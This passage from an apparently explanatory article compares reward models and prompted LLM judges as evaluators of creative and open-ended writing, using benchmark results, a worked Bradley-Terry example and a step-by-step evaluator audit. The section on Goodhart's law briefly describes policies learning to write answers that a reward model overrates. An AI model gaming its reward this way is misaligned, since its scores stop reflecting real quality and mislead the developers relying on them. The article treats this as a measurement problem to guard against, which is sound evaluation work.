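| Reward models | 78% accuracy (best) | 52.7% accuracy (average) | Correlations of 0.08 to 0.46 |
| Prompted judges | 73% accuracy (best) | 53.9% accuracy (average) | Correlations of 0.33 and 0.43 |

To give the prompted judges in *LitBench* a good chance, Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts, chose the most accurate one for each model family on 500 training pairs, and showed the judges every test pair in both orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the Reddit votes on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models agreed on 70% or 71%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B on 58%. The best reward model started from a Llama model of the same size and reached 78%, so training added about 20 percentage points. Length can't explain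 this result, because the test pairs are balanced for length.

A generative reward model that only named the better story was about as accurate as the ordinary reward model. Another, trained to write an explanation before choosing, reached only 72% accuracy. Its training explanations came from GPT-4.1, which was right on only 70% of the test pairs, so it may have learned some of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

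On WritingPreferenceBench, reward models did much worse. Ying and colleagues had 20 language models write texts in English and Chinese and removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or obvious failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. They clearly preferred one text in each of the final 1,800 pairs, and in English the better texts averaged 2.9 and the worse ones 1.6. Even so, four reward models that output a single score picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 prompted judges did so 53.9% of the time.

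Some models did better than these averages suggest. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model trained on general preferences, was right on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Among the judges, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3 reached only 48.1%.

The paper's headline result for generative reward models, 81.8%, is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The average across all three generative models and both languages tested is about 64.6%. Another model of the same size, which also wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, reached only 56.8% in English, so written reasoning can't fully explain the 81.8%.

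The results table also seems to contain an error. The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of eight genres and in the overall average, although the models are very different. Leaving out both rows would raise the reward models' average only to 54.7%, so the error hardly affects the conclusion. The paper also emphasises that scores vary widely between genres, with AceMath-7B scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry, for example. But almost all the percentages for Chinese poetry fit a sample of 11 pairs, which is far too small to support that claim.

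Length is a more serious problem. The paper describes the pairs as length-matched, but the better English texts average 1,450 words and the worse ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap. The gap may have helped evaluators that prefer longer texts and hurt those that penalize length. To find out which evaluators were affected, researchers would have to compare each one's accuracy on pairs where the better text is longer with its accuracy on the rest.

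### Answers of similar quality

Infinity-Chat tests how closely an evaluator's scores follow people's ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 15 answers to each of 50 questions and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They calculated the rank correlation between the answers' average human ratings and each evaluator's scores, then repeated this after removing answers with unusually high or low ratings, which left 598 of the 750.

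| Evaluator | All answers | Answers of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o, asked about overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, asked about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty | 0.33 | 0.18 |

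The best reward model and the better GPT-4o prompt did about equally well. Neither result is impressive, because a much cruder method came close. It scored each answer by how predictable its wording was to an ordinary language model, without asking the model to judge anything. Across 56 such models, these scores had correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with the human ratings.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the lower correlations in the last column as a weakness of current evaluators, which they suspect have trained mostly on pairs with clear differences in quality. But removing extreme answers lowers a correlation even if the evaluator is just as good on those that remain. If u is the share of the original standard deviation in quality that remains, and the size of the evaluator's errors stays the same, a correlation of ρ becomes

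$$\rho' = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

If the ratings follow a bell curve, removing the most extreme fifth leaves about 66% of the standard deviation. That alone would lower GPT-4o's correlation from 0.43 to about 0.30, close to the actual 0.28. So the results don't show that evaluators get worse at judging similar answers. But their scores still contain little information about which of two similar answers people would prefer, which matters when comparing two good chatbots.

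The correlations may also understate how well the reward models can evaluate answers. Jiang and colleagues calculated them across the answers to all 50 questions together, but the zero point of a reward model's scores can shift between questions. Correlations calculated within each question would be a fairer test.

### Why might a reward model do well on one benchmark and badly on another?

The most likely reason is in-domain training, meaning training on the same kind of text and the same people's preferences that the test uses. The reward models in *LitBench* were trained on votes from the same Reddit forum that supplied the test pairs. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, wordplay or dark humour. A reward model could learn these preferences from tens of thousands of examples. The reward models tested on WritingPreferenceBench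 were not trained in-domain. AceMath-7B was made to grade mathematics, and the others were trained on general preferences about chatbots.

Gehrmann found a similar advantage for specialised training when he tested how well evaluators judge whether an article supports its summary. A metric trained for this task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for prompted models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He cautions that the trained metric may have learned quirks of the annotations that the prompted models had no chance to learn.

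In-domain training can't explain the whole difference between the two writing benchmarks, because the prompted judges, which weren't trained for either one, also did worse on WritingPreferenceBench. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 71% of pairs in *LitBench* but only 49% of the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. For o4-mini, the figures were 70% and 57%.

One possible reason is formatting. Under their guidelines, annotators should give a low score to text that follows a rigid template, such as one in which every paragraph starts with a subheading. Most of the judges in Soumik's tests strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points. If the judges here share this preference, they may have chosen the texts that annotators marked down as formulaic. Researchers could test this conjecture by removing the formatting from both texts and running the judges again.

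Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on stories written by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model scored them. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowdworkers then compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

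The reward model's preferences therefore carried over to new stories, but only weakly. These pairs were the easiest possible test for it, because each contained the stories it ranked best and worst out of 64. Two stories from the middle of its ranking would probably have split the voters more evenly. Using the reward model's ranking to choose the pairs also makes the comparison slightly unfair to Claude, which might have matched people better on the stories Claude itself ranked best and worst.

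Running the *LitBench* reward model on the English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench would directly test whether its 5-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes mainly from in-domain training. If it does, most of the lead should disappear on those pairs, and a reward model trained on the WritingPreferenceBench annotators' scores should beat both models.

The choice between a reward model and a prompted judge depends partly on how much preference data the developer has. Training a reward model is practical with tens of thousands of preference pairs from the intended readers. Fein and colleagues needed at most a day to train theirs on one machine with eight GPUs. Without such data, they consider a strong prompted judge a reasonable substitute. An off-the-shelf reward model trained on general chatbot preferences has no obvious advantage over a prompted judge on creative writing.

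### What a reward model's score can't measure

Unlike a prompted judge, a reward model cannot take new grading instructions. A travel company that needs 150-word posts for a printed brochure can only add the limit to the writing prompt and hope the reward model was trained on enough similar requests.

However, the advantage of prompted judges is smaller than it looks. Gehrmann cites two studies in which the details of a judge's instructions had little effect on its performance, and concludes that judges rely heavily on criteria they have already learned.

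Gehrmann also argues that a reward model for training chatbots must judge much more than writing quality. For example, it has to reward a refusal when the developer wants one and penalise offensive language. These rules differ between companies and applications. Such a model could give a good horror story a low score for being violent, even though its readers want the violence.

The missing zero point also limits what an average score can show. Suppose a reward model scores answers from two systems, X and Y, to the same three prompts. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

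| Prompt | X | Y | X's lead | Predicted chance that people prefer X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| Average | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 51% |

X is well ahead on average score, Y wins two of the three prompts, and they are practically level on average predicted chance. All three results summarize the same scores correctly, but they measure different things. The average score depends mostly on prompt 1, where X's lead is eight times as large as Y's lead on either of the other prompts. That lead is also suspicious because it implies a 99.97% chance that a person would prefer X's answer, and people rarely agree that much about open-ended answers.

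For finding out which system people would choose more often, the predicted chance is the best of the three, provided the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with a predicted 73% chance of winning win about 73% of the time. Gehrmann notes that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 don't test calibration. A developer can test it by grouping pairs with similar predicted chances and comparing each group's predictions with people's votes.

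None of these summaries can be compared across different sets of prompts. Replacing prompt 1 with one whose baseline is 12 points lower would reduce both systems' averages by 4 points, even if neither system had become worse. If a company's average reward rises from 2.3 to 4.3 in a year, that isn't evidence of improvement unless the company used the same prompts and the same reward model both times.

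Scoring answers one at a time doesn't show whether a system repeats itself. Jiang and colleagues prompted 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. A reward model would score the fiftieth river metaphor as highly as the first. Measuring variety requires a separate metric, such as how similar a system's answers are to one another.

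### Why a reward model shouldn't grade the systems it trained

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics should share methods, but that neither should replace the other. His reason is Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A policy trained on a reward model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, including answers that it overrates. Evaluating the policy with the same reward model is circular, because the reward model overrates those answers again.

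When a reward model selects the best of n answers, its own scores can overstate the improvement. Suppose its score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With best-of-64, the selected answer scores on average about 3.3 points more than a typical answer. Only half of this gain is real, because quality and error contribute equally, on average, to a high score. A second evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the reward model's would measure the real gain, about 1.7 points on average.

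Another evaluator may share some of the reward model's errors. If its errors are the same size and have a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's, it would show a gain of about 2.5 points. A second reward model trained on the same preference data is therefore a poor check on the first. A prompted judge is usually better, although it can share the reward model's bias toward length or formatting.

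In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoided direct circularity by using different models for training rewards and evaluation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts with scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.3% to 61.2%. A second policy, trained only on maths problems with a program that checked the answers, reached 29.9%.

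The policy trained with the reward model also wrote longer answers. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a prompted judge, it won 79.4% of comparisons, while the maths-trained policy won 64.2%. Correcting for length and formatting lowered these figures only slightly, to 77.0% and 62.8%. The judge and both policies belong to the Qwen family, but any bias towards that family should have helped both policies about equally.

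The policy trained with the reward model also improved from 71.6% to 79.2% on maths problems with known answers. A flattering tone or extra bullet points can't raise that score, so the training must have taught the policy more than how to please evaluators. The study is good evidence that the chat answers really improved, but the size of the improvement is less certain because no people judged the answers.

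### How to audit an evaluator

Before comparing systems on open-ended prompts, a developer can test the evaluator. The same procedure works for reward models and prompted judges.

1. Collect several answers from each system to a few hundred prompts that represent the intended use. Find out whether anyone trained or selected a system with the evaluator, or with a model that learned from the same preference data. If so, use a different evaluator.
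2. Take about 200 of the answers and have a language model write a longer and a shorter version of each with the same content, using the method of rewriting twice described earlier. Ask people and the evaluator to compare the versions. The evaluator has an excess preference for length if it picks the longer version clearly more often than people do, and an excess penalty if it does so clearly less often. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on each rate is about 7 percentage points.
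3. Calculate the within-prompt correlation between score and length, and do the same for human ratings of the same answers. A prompted judge that only compares pairs needs a different check here, such as its accuracy when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter.
4. Add a hedge to some answers and flattery to others, and see how much the verdicts change. If the prompts include factual questions, also add a wrong suggestion from the user.
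5. Rank the systems with a reward model and with a prompted judge on the same prompts. Show the judge each pair in both orders.
6. Give people the pairs on which the two evaluators disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Don't tell them which system wrote which answer.

An evaluator that fails a test can still be suitable for some purposes, depending on how the systems being compared differ. A length bias hardly matters if all the systems write answers of about the same length, but a penalty on hedging matters a great deal if one system admits uncertainty more often than another.

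The sample of agreements in step 6 is meant to catch mistakes that both evaluators make. Suppose the reward model matches people on 78% of pairs and the judge on 73%, as the best ones did in *LitBench*. If their errors were independent, they would agree with each other on 63% of pairs and be right about 91% of those. If they agree on 80% of pairs instead, they share more errors than they would by chance, and they are right about only 82% of the pairs they agree on. A developer who checked only the disagreements would miss these shared errors.

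### When only the judge prefers the longer system

Suppose system A writes longer answers than system B, and a developer compares them on 500 prompts. The LLM judge rates A's answer higher on 64% of the prompts, and the reward model does so on 48%. The developer can't tell from this gap alone which evaluator is wrong. The judge may be biased towards length, or the reward model may be penalising long answers, as newer ones can. A's answers could also be better because of what the extra words add.

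The developer can narrow down the explanation by changing the answers and running the evaluators again.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The judge prefers B's answers after a rewriter has padded them without adding content | The judge rewards length |
| The judge still prefers A after a rewriter has cut its answers to B's length and kept the main points | The judge prefers A's content or style |
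| The judge's preference for A disappears when both answers are in plain prose | The judge rewards formatting |
| The reward model gives A's answers higher scores after a rewriter has removed only repetition | The reward model penalises repetition, which may be reasonable |
| The reward model prefers B even where people find A's extra detail useful | The reward model penalises length or undervalues detail |

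More than one of these can be true. People's votes then show how much each evaluator's mistakes affect the comparison. In this invented case, the developer has people judge all 140 prompts on which the evaluators disagree, plus 50 on which both evaluators chose A and 50 on which both chose B.

| Evaluators' choices | Prompts | People's choice of A | Estimated wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 210 | 42 of 50 | 176 |
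| Both chose B | 150 | 8 of 50 | 24 |
| Judge A, reward model B | 110 | 44 of 110 | 44 |
| Judge B, reward model A | 30 | 15 of 30 | 15 |
| Total | 500 | | 259 |

People would therefore prefer A on about 52% of prompts, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is too close to tell which system people prefer, and the judge's 64% was misleading. This estimate took 240 human comparisons instead of 500.

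If people had instead chosen A on 80 of the 110 prompts where only the judge preferred it, A's estimated share would be 59%. The judge would then be closer to the truth, and the developer should look for a length penalty in the reward model.
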